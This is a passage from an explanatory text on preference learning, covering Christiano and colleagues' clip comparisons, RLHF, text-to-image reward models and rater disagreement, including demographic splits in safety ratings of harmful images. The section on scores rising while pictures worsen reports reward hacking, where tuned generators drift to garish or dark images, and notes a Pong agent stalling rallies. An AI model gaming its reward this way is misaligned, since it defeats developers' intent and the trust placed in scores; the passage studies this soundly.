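2. The software cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from recordings of this behaviour. A person picks the better clip, calls them equal or answers "can't tell".
3. The reward model trains on all the choices so far, and its new predictions become the reward in the first process.

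The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, and the sum of these numbers is the clip's score. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that the person prefers one clip to the other. The loss is the cross-entropy described above. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers discarded pairs that the person could not compare.

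They made one change to the formula. In the ordinary version, the predicted chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the gap between two clips grows. But people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, so that half of those, or 5%, go to each clip:

P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.05

Suppose a rater picks the clip that the reward model scores 10 points lower. The loss is 10 under the ordinary formula but only 3 under this one, so a few mistakes cannot distort the reward model much.

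The adjustment treats disagreement as accidental, so the model cannot represent a contractor who consistently prefers a different style of play. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, also assumes a Bradley–Terry rater and warns that ignoring systematic bias can lead to poor inferences about what people prefer.

To save labour, the researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of people's choices, drew about ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This disagreement measures the models' uncertainty, not disagreement between people. The researchers call the method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

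### Human and simulated raters

Christiano and colleagues compared human raters with a simulated one that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. The difference in results shows roughly how much human mistakes and inconsistency hurt performance.

People made 700 comparisons for each robot task. With 700 simulated choices, the system did nearly as well as one trained directly on the true reward, and with 1,400 it did slightly better. Human choices were between half as efficient and fully as efficient as simulated ones, depending on the task. Human choices did better than simulated ones on one task, making a four-legged robot walk, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips where it stood upright.

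Each Atari game needed 5,500 comparisons. Human choices usually worked about as well as the same number of simulated choices or slightly worse, and often matched the results of 40% fewer simulated choices. In the driving game Enduro, human choices worked better than simulated ones because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, while the game's own score gave the system little to learn from at first. In Qbert, the system trained on human choices failed to complete the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. These differences between human and simulated choices are rough, since each human result comes from a single run.

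The researchers suggest that human choices did worse because contractors made errors, were inconsistent with one another and worked at an uneven pace. They do not report how often two contractors agreed, so we cannot tell how much each of these factors contributed. Agreement was probably high, because the contractors were following written instructions rather than expressing personal taste. For one robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use its height to break ties. An average over raters is a sensible target when they all apply the same written rule.

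The method is more useful for goals that nobody has programmed. The researchers used 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The result shows that the method can learn what one small team wants, but it does not test what happens when raters want different things.

Christiano and colleagues tested scores against comparisons too. On the robot tasks, a reward model trained to predict comparisons worked much better than one trained to predict total reward, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. They had chosen comparisons mainly because they found that people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring.

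In one experiment that bears directly on the dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model was therefore trained only on the clumsy behaviour of a beginner, and its predictions became unreliable as the system improved. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The reward model had fitted the early clips, but those clips did not determine how it would score behaviour that no rater had seen.

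Asking for new comparisons throughout training largely avoided this, which supports Hibbard's later view that recognition should keep learning. The approach works as long as raters see the strange behaviour before it does harm and can tell that it is wrong, both of which are easy in Pong.

### From games to language models

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI applied the method to text by having people compare passages written by a language model, and in 2020 they did the same with summaries. For InstructGPT in 2022, about 40 contractors ranked several answers to the same request, a reward model learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning tuned the language model to score well. OpenAI used much the same procedure for ChatGPT later that year, and other developers adopted it under the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant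 from 2023, needs no separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry formula. The raters' task has changed more than the mathematics. The Atari contractors could follow a rule about which clip was better, while people who compare two answers to a personal question often have to rely on their own values. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the training treated their disagreements as noise around a single score.

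## Generated images: preference models for text-to-image systems

A text-to-image system turns a written request, called a *prompt*, into a picture. Since 2023, developers have tuned these systems much as Christiano and colleagues trained their game-playing systems. People compare several pictures made from the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the image generator learns to produce pictures that score higher. But no written rule defines which picture is better, and raters often disagree. In one of the earliest datasets, two raters preferred the same picture only 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

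### From a prompt to a tuned generator

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built ImageReward, the first general-purpose reward model for text-to-image systems. They took 10,000 prompts from real users, each with four to nine pictures. Raters scored every picture for how well it matched the prompt, how well formed it was and whether it was harmless, then ranked the pictures for each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine pictures contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and the 8,878 usable prompts yielded 136,892 comparisons in total.

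The reward model takes a prompt and a picture, outputs one number and trains with the Bradley–Terry loss.

Tuning the generator needed a new method because the usual reinforcement learning methods need the probability that a model assigns to each output. Language models provide this probability, but most image generators are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, and they don't provide it. Because the reward model is a neural network, Xu and colleagues could calculate how a small change to a picture would change its score, then trace that effect back to the generator's weights.

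In their setup, generating an image takes 40 steps, and the image's score reliably indicates the final quality only after about 30. The method therefore stops at a random step between 30 and 40, estimates the finished image, and adjusts the generator's weights to raise that estimate's score. The researchers also kept training the generator on ordinary captioned images, because otherwise it quickly overfitted to the reward model.

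For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), people wrote their own prompts in a web app and picked one of two pictures. The app then replaced the rejected picture and asked again. The person who wrote a prompt knows best what it meant, so these choices are a good record of what users want. But only that person judged each pair, so the data can't be used to measure how much people agree. The reward model PickScore was trained on these choices.

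The Human Preference Score began the same year with about 25,000 cases in which users picked one picture out of four. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) expanded the data to about 800,000 comparisons by recruited raters.

### What 65% agreement allows

Xu and colleagues found that two of their raters agreed on 65.3% of comparisons, and two of the researchers on 71.2%. The reward model predicted 65.1% of the choices in its test set, about the same as the rate of agreement between the two raters. As with faces, though, agreement between two people is not the noise ceiling.

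If two raters agree on 65.3% of pairs, the ceiling for a model that predicts a single rater's choice without knowing anything about that rater is between about 65% and 78%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. The ceiling is highest if the same share of raters, p, prefers the more popular picture in every pair. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.653 when p is about 0.78, so a model that always picks the popular picture would match a single rater 78% of the time. The ceiling is lowest if raters are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split over the rest, in which case the same model would match a single rater only 65% of the time.

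The test set makes the comparison even harder, because Xu and colleagues took it from raters who agreed more with the researchers, so agreement in the test set was probably above 65%.

Agreement also depends on which pictures people compare. *Human Preference Score v2* reports that raters agreed less when the two pictures came from generators of similar quality. Hönekopp found the same with faces, where leaving out the most and least attractive ones made raters seem to agree less.

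Agreement on a rating scale also looks higher when near matches count. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), three raters gave identical scores on a five-point scale to about 25% of the samples, and scores within one point of each other to about 85%. Some of these near matches would happen by chance. If three people drew scores at random, with a 40% chance of a 3, 20% each for 2 and 4, and 10% each for 1 and 5, all three scores would be within one point of each other 41% of the time.

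### HPSv3 and newer generators

Reward models become outdated as generators improve. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) argued that the 2023 datasets contain mostly pictures from early diffusion models and lack good photographs to represent the top of the quality scale. Their dataset has 1.17 million comparisons and includes pictures from 16 generators and 57,759 photographs from the internet. They chose the photographs by taking the top tenth of each category as scored by an aesthetic predictor, apparently LAION's. If so, its scores also influenced what counts as a good picture in this dataset.

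The table shows how often four reward models predicted the human choice in four test sets.

| Reward model | ImageReward test set | Pick-a-Pic | Human Preference Score v2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore (2023) | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| Human Preference Score v2 (2023) | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

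On the newest test set, the older models lose most of their advantage over guessing. On ImageReward's test set, by contrast, accuracy rose by less than two points in two years. We would expect such a small gain if disagreement among the raters meant that 65% was already close to the highest achievable accuracy, although HPSv3 also trained on choices made by people other than ImageReward's raters.

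Most of HPSv3's improvement came from a better network. It scored 63.5% on its own test set with CLIP, the image network behind several older reward models, and 76.3% with a modern vision-language model, before any change to how it handles uncertainty.

Newer projects extend this work to image editing and other media. They differ most in what they do when raters disagree.

### Discarding disagreement

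The simplest way to handle disagreement is to delete disputed samples. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for reward models that judge text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students in computer science judged each pair against a criterion written for that pair, and could call a tie. The researchers removed 23% of samples because the criteria were invalid, then another 15% because the students' preferences conflicted. The total removed was 38% if both percentages refer to the original collection, or about 35% if the second refers to what remained after the first cut. The final benchmark has 3,725 pairs.

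The criteria told the students what to judge, which should have prevented some disagreement. Disagreement on 15% of the samples is therefore notable, especially among three people with such similar training.

Deleting disputed pairs is easy, but it wastes judgments the students had already made and removes the evidence that those pairs were difficult. If a reward model were trained only on agreed pairs, every preference in its training data would appear certain, and the Bradley–Terry loss would keep falling as the model widened the gap between the two scores. The model would have no examples from which to learn that people split 55% to 45% between two pictures. Jin and colleagues applied this filter to their benchmark, so it harms their evaluation rather than the training.

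### Talking it out

*EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a benchmark for image editing, in which a system changes a picture according to an instruction such as "remove the car". Two experts in generative AI looked at five edited versions together, pointed out flaws to each other and settled their differences to agree on one ranking, with ties allowed. After the researchers left out ties, the rankings gave 3,072 pairs.

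When experts judged whether an edit had left the rest of the picture alone, discussion raised the rate of full agreement by 12% compared with independent judging. One pair's rankings matched the majority of the whole group of experts more than 97% of the time.

Discussion works well for errors that one person can overlook. If one expert notices that the edit has changed the colour of a door, the other can look again and agree. It works less well for matters of taste, where the more confident expert may sway the other. The 97% figure is some evidence that this was rare, but all the raters were specialists, and other people may care about different flaws.

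The procedure requires two experts to work together, so their judgments are not independent. A joint ranking does not record who changed their mind, so researchers cannot measure how much the two disagreed. Luo and colleagues used this procedure only for the benchmark. They trained their reward model on scores from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, because collecting expert discussions for 70,000 training samples would have been very expensive.

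### Outvoting it

A larger panel lets the majority decide. *TIT-Score* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) pooled the judgments of 15 raters for LPG-Bench, a benchmark that tests how well 13 generators follow prompts averaging more than 250 words. Raters saw two pictures from the same prompt and chose the one that followed it better, or declared a tie. The researchers combined the answers into a ranking for each prompt, using a method based on the merge sort algorithm.

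Thirteen pictures form 78 pairs, but merge sort can rank them with at most 37 comparisons because it infers the rest. If A beats B and B beats C, it assumes that A beats C. If raters compared only the pairs the algorithm required, they skipped more than half the comparisons, but the results could not have revealed a circular majority, in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The benchmark's 200 prompts give 15,600 possible pairs, of which it keeps the 12,832 (82%) that were not ties. On these, ImageReward was right 51% of the time, and PickScore and a version of Human Preference Score v2 were right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. Adding raters can make labels more reliable, but a model trained on general preferences for short prompts cannot become good at checking a page of instructions that way. The researchers' best method, in which one AI model described the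 picture and another compared the description with the prompt, was right about 67% of the time.

Ma and colleagues used majorities for training as well as testing. They had 9 to 19 people judge each pair of pictures sent to raters, and trained only on pairs with more than 95% confidence among the raters. The raters' average "convergence" was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for Human Preference Score v2, which Ma and colleagues took as proof that their dataset was better.

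There are at least two other reasons why their raters might have agreed more. The new dataset covers a wider range of quality, from old generators to professional photographs, which makes many comparisons easier. The raters also had to pass a test by matching professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs, which keeps out careful people with different taste as well as careless people. Someone who agrees with the artists 80% of the time has a 63% chance of passing, while someone who agrees 70% of the time has a 24% chance.

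### Modelling it

A reward model can also represent uncertainty, as HPSv3 does by predicting a mean and a spread for each picture's score. To compare two pictures, it averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the scores each might have. If one picture's mean score is 2 points higher and neither score has any spread, the predicted chance that a rater prefers that picture is 88%. If the lead is the same but the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 2, the chance falls to about 78%.

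The gain in accuracy was small, from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPSv3's own test set and from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic. This may be partly because Ma and colleagues had already removed most of the disputed pairs from the training data. The remaining uncertainty came largely from the choices of individual users of the image generator Midjourney, and nobody had filtered those choices for agreement.

*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) predicts a probability for each level of a scale from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. A large "teacher" model writes out its reasoning about a picture before scoring it, and a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities without the reasoning. The student needs one unit of output, compared with about 750 for written reasoning, which makes it practical to score the huge number of pictures that tuning requires.

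The researchers say that these probabilities represent the model's uncertainty. They are not the shares of raters who gave each score, since most training pictures have only one human score. The training shifts probability towards that score and makes the gap between two pictures' average scores match the gap that the rater gave. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, it does not reward ever larger gaps. This approach is much cheaper than asking many people about every picture, but a wide distribution does not necessarily mean that raters are divided. The reported tests do not show whether it does, because they check only the average score and the resulting ranking of pictures.

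The scores are also more uniform than ordinary opinions would be. Raters worked from a manual with 15 to 20 example pictures for every level of each of four qualities, and the researchers used data only from raters whose audited accuracy was high enough. Pictures in the test set had several ratings, and the researchers dropped the highest and lowest before averaging.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, examined what comparisons can reveal about spread. They worked with text, but the mathematics applies equally to pictures. They return to Thurstone's more general law, in which each item has its own mean r and standard deviation s:

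P(A chosen over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. If we double every mean and standard deviation, all the probabilities stay the same. We therefore cannot use comparisons to distinguish a group with small differences and firm opinions from one with large differences and wide disagreement.

To solve this, Fang and colleagues also ask whether each item's quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of judgments put an item above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the first figure is only 69%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. Fang and colleagues proved that two such thresholds are always enough. They report better results than other methods on four collections of text preferences in which people's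 votes were often divided.

The method also needs threshold labels, but most existing datasets contain only comparisons. Fang and colleagues therefore generated the labels with other reward models and AI judges. This makes the method affordable, but the scale of the spread depends on AI scores as well as people's votes.

### What accuracy on agreed pairs leaves out

Researchers usually report how often a reward model picks the same image as the raters. If they have removed the disputed pairs, this accuracy doesn't measure how the model scores them. It would be the same whether the model agreed with a narrow majority, agreed with the minority or gave very different scores to two images that people saw as equal.

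*Z-Reward* shows how much the choice of pairs can affect test results. It tests its models on all pairs with different human scores, then on only those pairs whose scores differ by more than half a point. This filters by the size of the gap rather than by votes, but the effect is similar because people tend to agree about large differences.

| Model | All pairs with different scores | Pairs more than half a point apart |
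|---|---|---|
| Large model, before training | 74.4% | 95.4% |
| Large model, after training | 89.6% | 98.9% |
| Small model, before training | 65.6% | 75.0% |
| Small model, after learning from the large one | 88.6% | 98.0% |

Removing close pairs raised the untrained large model's accuracy by 21 points, more than training did. It also eliminated most of the measured gain from training, because both versions were nearly perfect on the easy pairs. If half of the pairs were easy, the untrained model got about 53% of the close ones right and the trained model about 80%.

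Ties also lower measured accuracy. *Omni-Reward*'s own reward model was right 73.7% of the time on the test without ties and 65.4% with them, partly because a third possible answer makes a correct guess less likely.

The missing pairs matter most when developers use a reward model to tune a generator. The generator makes several pictures from one prompt, and the reward model ranks them. These pictures come from the same system and are often of similar quality. Raters disagree most about such pictures, and a filtered test provides the least information about how well the reward model ranks them.

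### Following instructions and looking good

Raters disagree partly because they are asked one question about several qualities. For *EditReward*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had raters score edited pictures from 1 to 4 on two qualities. *Instruction following* is whether the edit did what the user asked and nothing else, and *visual quality* is whether the result looks realistic, clean and attractive.

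Agreement was measured with two coefficients. *Fleiss' kappa* extends kappa to more than two raters and counts all differences equally, so the difference between scores of 3 and 4 counts as much as the difference between 1 and 4. *Krippendorff's alpha* can give small differences less weight. It equals 1 − D₀/Dₑ, where D₀ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance.

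| Quality in EditReward-Data | Krippendorff's alpha | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.676 | 0.416 |
| Visual quality | 0.572 | 0.320 |

Both coefficients are lower for visual quality, which Wu and colleagues conclude is inherently more subjective. That is plausible, but the pictures may also have differed less in quality than in how well they matched their prompts, which would lower Dₑ and with it the coefficient. The coefficients must come from a sample that several people scored, because only one expert scored each picture in the training data.

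The reward model, EditReward, predicts a mean and a spread for each of the two qualities, then combines the means. Predicting the qualities separately raised its accuracy on one public benchmark from 60.2% to 64.0%.

Wu and colleagues also train on ties. If picture A follows the instruction better and picture B looks better, they enter the pair twice, once with A as the winner and once with B. The loss compares only the combined scores, and for two opposite labels it is lowest when those scores are equal. In effect, the model learns that the pair is a tie, much as Christiano and colleagues' model did when each clip got half a vote, although Wu and colleagues say that it learns about trade-offs.

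EditReward tested its reward model by using it to choose training data for Step1X-Edit, an image-editing system. Training on all 46,000 examples raised the system's overall score from 6.44 to 6.78 out of 10, and training on the 20,000 that the reward model rated highest raised it to 7.09. The whole gain was in following instructions, where the score rose from 7.13 to 7.85, while the score for visual quality fell from 7.00 to 6.93. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave these scores, so they don't show whether people would have noticed the difference.

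### When scores rise and pictures get worse

Tuning a generator against a reward model can produce pictures that people prefer. Jin and colleagues tuned one with *Z-Reward* and had professional raters compare its pictures with those of the untuned version for 400 prompts, without knowing which was which. The tuned version's win rate was 41.3 percentage points higher than the original's, though the original could still have won up to 29% of the comparisons.

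Tuning can also go wrong through *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its score without doing what its developers wanted. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, documented this in FLUX.1-dev, a widely used generator. When they tuned the generator with Human Preference Score v2, the score kept rising, but after about 160 training steps the pictures turned garish and oversaturated. With a newer reward model, UnifiedReward, the pictures grew unnaturally dark while their scores rose.

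One explanation is that raters tend to like slightly richer colours. A reward model that learns this from ordinary pictures may give even higher scores to colours far stronger than any its raters saw. Yudkowsky raised this problem with his smileys. The same failure can occur without training the generator. Ma and colleagues repeatedly picked the best of several pictures, added noise to it and generated new versions. When they used PickScore to pick, the results were also oversaturated.

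The *Pref-GRPO* researchers trace the problem to a step in *GRPO*, a popular reinforcement learning method. The generator makes a group of pictures from one prompt, and each picture's reward becomes an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The generator then learns to make pictures with positive advantages more likely. Suppose four pictures score 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if they had scored 1, 2, 3 and 4. Tiny differences, which may be only noise or a slight bias in the reward model, therefore affect training as much as large ones. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage".

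Their solution replaces scores with comparisons. An AI judge compares every picture in the group with every other, and each picture's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. In the table of results, the prompt-following score is the percentage of checks passed on the researchers' own benchmark, as assessed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| How FLUX.1-dev was tuned | Prompt following | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
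|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tuned | 61.3 | 1.27 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| Human Preference Score v2 | 58.8 | 1.34 | 22.62 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward, scores | 63.6 | 1.38 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward, scores turned into win rates | 64.3 | 1.39 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO, win rates from an AI judge | 69.5 | 1.44 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO did best on every measure, and its pictures did not drift towards saturated colour or darkness. But the explanation is incomplete, because the method also divides win rates by their standard deviation. If the judge ranks the four nearly identical pictures above consistently, their win rates are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and their advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Win rates do stop one unusually high score from dominating a group, and comparing two similar pictures side by side may be more accurate than scoring them separately.

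The researchers' experiment suggests that using a better judge mattered more than converting scores into win rates. Converting UnifiedReward's scores visibly reduced the drift towards darkness but raised the prompt-following score by only 0.7 points. Switching to the judge that compares pictures directly raised it by another 5.1 points.

The table also shows why one preference model is a poor check on another. The researchers treated ImageReward, PickScore and the aesthetic score as independent measures of quality. All three gave higher scores to the generator tuned with Human Preference Score v2, although its pictures tended to be oversaturated and followed prompts less well. If these models all reward strong colour, their agreement has the same weakness as agreement among raters who share a stereotype.

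Comparisons add a moderate amount of time to training. With eight pictures per group, calculating rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3. With 16, it took 22 seconds instead of 5, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group's size.

To test the method with unreliable judgments, Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the comparisons at random during training. The prompt-following score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9, still well above the result with UnifiedReward's scores. They describe 10% as roughly the rate at which people disagree about images, which looks far too low. If every pair has a right answer and each rater gets 10% wrong independently, two raters will disagree on 18% of pairs. Xu and colleagues' raters disagreed on 35%, which under the same assumptions would mean each was wrong 22% of the time.

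Random reversals are also the easiest kind of error for the method to tolerate. They turn a win rate of w into 0.1 + 0.8w on average, which brings the pictures' win rates closer together but keeps them in the same order, and dividing by the standard deviation restores most of the difference. A judge that always prefers darker pictures would change the order in every group. The test shows that the method tolerates careless mistakes, but not that it tolerates a shared bias or a real division of opinion.

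### One score for everyone, or one for each user

Developers who train one score for all users assume that most users want much the same thing. Xu and colleagues list departures from "average or mainstream" taste among the problems that tuning should fix, alongside deformed limbs and ignored instructions. The case for a common standard is strong for limbs and instructions, since hardly anyone wants deformed hands or an image that ignores the prompt. Developers can also train a common score on hundreds of thousands of choices, whereas most individuals will supply only a few.

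HPSv3 also predicts individuals' choices fairly well. It matched 72.8% of the choices in Pick-a-Pic, where each user judged pictures for their own prompt, although the model had no information about the user. The other 27% must come from the model's mistakes, users' inconsistency and personal taste. Only personal taste would justify a separate score for each person, and measuring it would require repeated judgments like those in Hönekopp's experiments.

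The argument for personal scores is that optimisation makes a small mismatch between a common score and a user's taste more important. If the common score slightly favours glossy pictures, a user who dislikes gloss can still find a plain one among the outputs of an untuned generator, but a generator tuned to that score may no longer produce any.

*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses Pick-a-Pic to test rewards fitted to individual users. It takes the 631 people with the most recorded choices, sets aside 50 pairs from each for testing and trains on the rest. Across all 31,550 test pairs, the average accuracy has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, small enough to detect even a slight overall benefit. For one person's 50 pairs, the standard error is 6 or 7 points, too large to show whether that user gained or lost. Individual results matter because Goree and colleagues found that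 personalising an aesthetic model helped some people and hurt others. The most active users are also the easiest to model, and a newcomer with ten choices may do worse. A reward fitted to so few choices would probably contain more errors for a generator to exploit.

Users could instead state their preferences in words. Jin and colleagues trained the *Omni-Reward* model partly on 69,000 pairs of answers, each with a written preference that determines which answer is better. The model's accuracy on their benchmark was 20% higher than the starting model's, and they credit this kind of training with making its scores adapt to what a user asks for. This approach requires no history of a user's choices, but users have to be able to describe what they like. An AI model wrote the preferences for the training pairs, so they may be tidier than what real users would write.

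The two approaches can be combined. Wu and colleagues' raters agreed more about whether an edit followed the instruction than about how good it looked, so a developer could score instruction-following the same way for all users and fit only the appearance score to each user.

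## Harmful images: disagreement between groups of raters

Developers can fit an image generator's style to each user, but they must also decide which images it should refuse to make for anyone. They train and test safety filters on raters' judgments of whether images are harmful, and usually reduce those judgments to one label per image, safe or unsafe. If men and women, or different ethnic groups, see harm differently, that label will match some groups' views better than others'. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, looked for such differences with the DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation) dataset, in which raters from 30 demographic groups judged the same images.

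### A thousand images and thirty groups

The 1,000 images come from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find innocent-looking prompts that make generators produce unsafe pictures. The researchers chose 300 sexually explicit images, 250 violent ones and 450 that show bias, meaning stereotypes or hate.

Five expert raters trained in safety policy had already judged every image in the challenge, and Rastogi and colleagues deliberately picked images for DIVE that divided opinion. The experts were unanimous about 78% of the challenge's images but only 42% of those in DIVE. Raters therefore agree less in DIVE than they would about all the challenge's images.

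The 30 groups combine two genders, three age bands (18 to 27, 28 to 43, and 44 or over) and five ethnicities. The researchers recruited 23 to 25 people for each group through Prolific, a website for paid studies. All lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English and had agreed in advance to see harmful content, so the people most easily upset by it probably did not take part. According to Google's *Dataset Card for DIVE* (2025), 707 people took part, and the researchers excluded 70 for poor-quality work. The remaining 637 each judged about 50 images, so each image has roughly 32 ratings, about one from each group.

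Raters saw the prompt first and could skip the image. For the two main questions, they rated how harmful they found the image themselves and how harmful other people would find it, from 0 ("not at all harmful") to 4 ("completely harmful"). They could also answer "unsure", name the type of harm and add a comment.

### Agreement within and between groups

Overall agreement among raters was only 0.24 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. A figure this low could mean that all the raters disagree with one another, or that raters agree within a few groups but the groups disagree.

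Suppose two groups of 20 people judge ten images as harmful or safe. Within each group, 19 of the 20 agree with each other on every image, but the two majorities give opposite answers on four images.

| Number of images | Group A: votes for "harmful" | Group B: votes for "harmful" | All 40 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 38 |
| 3 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 20 |
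| 2 | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 |

Half of all votes are for "harmful", so two people answering at random would disagree half the time. Two members of the same group disagree 10% of the time, which gives an alpha of 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80. A member of A and a member of B disagree on average 42% of the time, which gives an alpha of 0.16. Across all pairs of raters, alpha is 0.47, well below the two thirds that researchers often treat as a minimum. A developer who saw only 0.47 might blame careless raters or a vague question, although each group is nearly unanimous.

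Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turned this comparison into a measure, which DIVE uses. They divide agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means belonging to the group makes no difference. In the example, the ratio is about 5. To test for significance, they shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times and count how often a random group gets a ratio as extreme as the real group's.

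The table shows some of the results for DIVE, using the higher of each rater's two harm scores.

| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Women | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| White raters | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1.06 |
| Black raters | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Black raters aged 18 to 27 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| Black raters aged 28 to 43 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 |
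| Black raters aged 44 or over | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.06 |
| East Asian raters aged 44 or over | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

After a correction for the number of groups tested, the ratio was significant for Black raters as a whole and for the two younger Black groups. Black raters as a whole agreed with one another about as much as raters in general did, but less with raters outside the group. Raters in the two younger groups also agreed more within their own group, which a comparison by ethnicity alone would not have shown.

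Rastogi and colleagues take these results as evidence that demographic groups have distinct views of harm. That seems right for younger Black raters, but even their agreement of 0.33 is far from the near-unanimity of the example, so most of the disagreement in DIVE is between members of the same group. Low overall agreement does not imply a demographic split either. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports the same overall agreement, 0.24, for chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, and finds that demographics predicted those ratings only weakly.

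### Who saw more harm, and where

| Raters | Average harm to self | Average harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |

The differences are real but modest. A randomly chosen Black rater has a 0.57 probability of giving a higher score for personal harm than a randomly chosen White rater, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The figure is 0.55 for women and men, and only 0.503 for the youngest and oldest raters.

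The gaps between groups shrink by about half when raters judge harm to others rather than to themselves. Many people who did not feel harmed by an image evidently thought that someone else might be. If a developer asks only "Is this harmful?", the size of the group differences will depend on which kind of harm raters have in mind.

Rastogi and colleagues simulated small panels to see how much the choice of raters could change a safety label. They drew five ratings of an image from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set and checked whether only one average crossed the threshold for "unsafe". They repeated this 100 times and counted the images for which the panels disagreed at least half the time. Of the 450 bias images, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters passed, while White panels passed 17 that the others flagged. Panels of women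 flagged 9 to 14 images that the other raters passed in each of the three categories. South Asian and Black panels also flagged images in the violence category that others passed.

That is around 6% of the bias images for an ethnic group, and some of them may be due to chance. Each ethnic group gave only about six ratings per image, so drawing five of them 100 times mostly reuses the same people's answers. Running the simulation on randomly formed groups of the same size would show how many such images to expect when group membership makes no difference.

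### Whom experts and classifiers match

Most safety labels come from far smaller panels. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), for example, two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers chose the safety classifier that matched these labels most often (89%). The two people agreed well before the discussion (kappa of 0.79), but their agreement cannot show whether people from other backgrounds would have chosen the same labels.

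DIVE's experts did not consistently agree with any one group of raters. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same data, compared each group's most common score with the experts' verdict. Black raters matched the experts best on bias but worst at the top of the scale on violence, because they gave high scores to images that the experts judged safe. Latinx raters matched the experts worst on sexual images. Nobody recorded the experts' demographics, so the data cannot separate the effect of their training from that of their backgrounds.

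In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tested whether images in DIVE that a group scores higher are more likely to be unsafe. Latinx and East Asian groups did worst when the standard was the experts' verdicts, and Black groups did worst when it was the other raters' scores. A developer who kept only the raters whose scores tracked the crowd's would therefore tend to drop Black raters, although they did not stand out as poor judges when compared with the experts. Mishra and colleagues warn against simply optimising for the crowd's judgment, and recommend looking at the disputed images before deciding whether a group is inconsistent or sees something that others miss.

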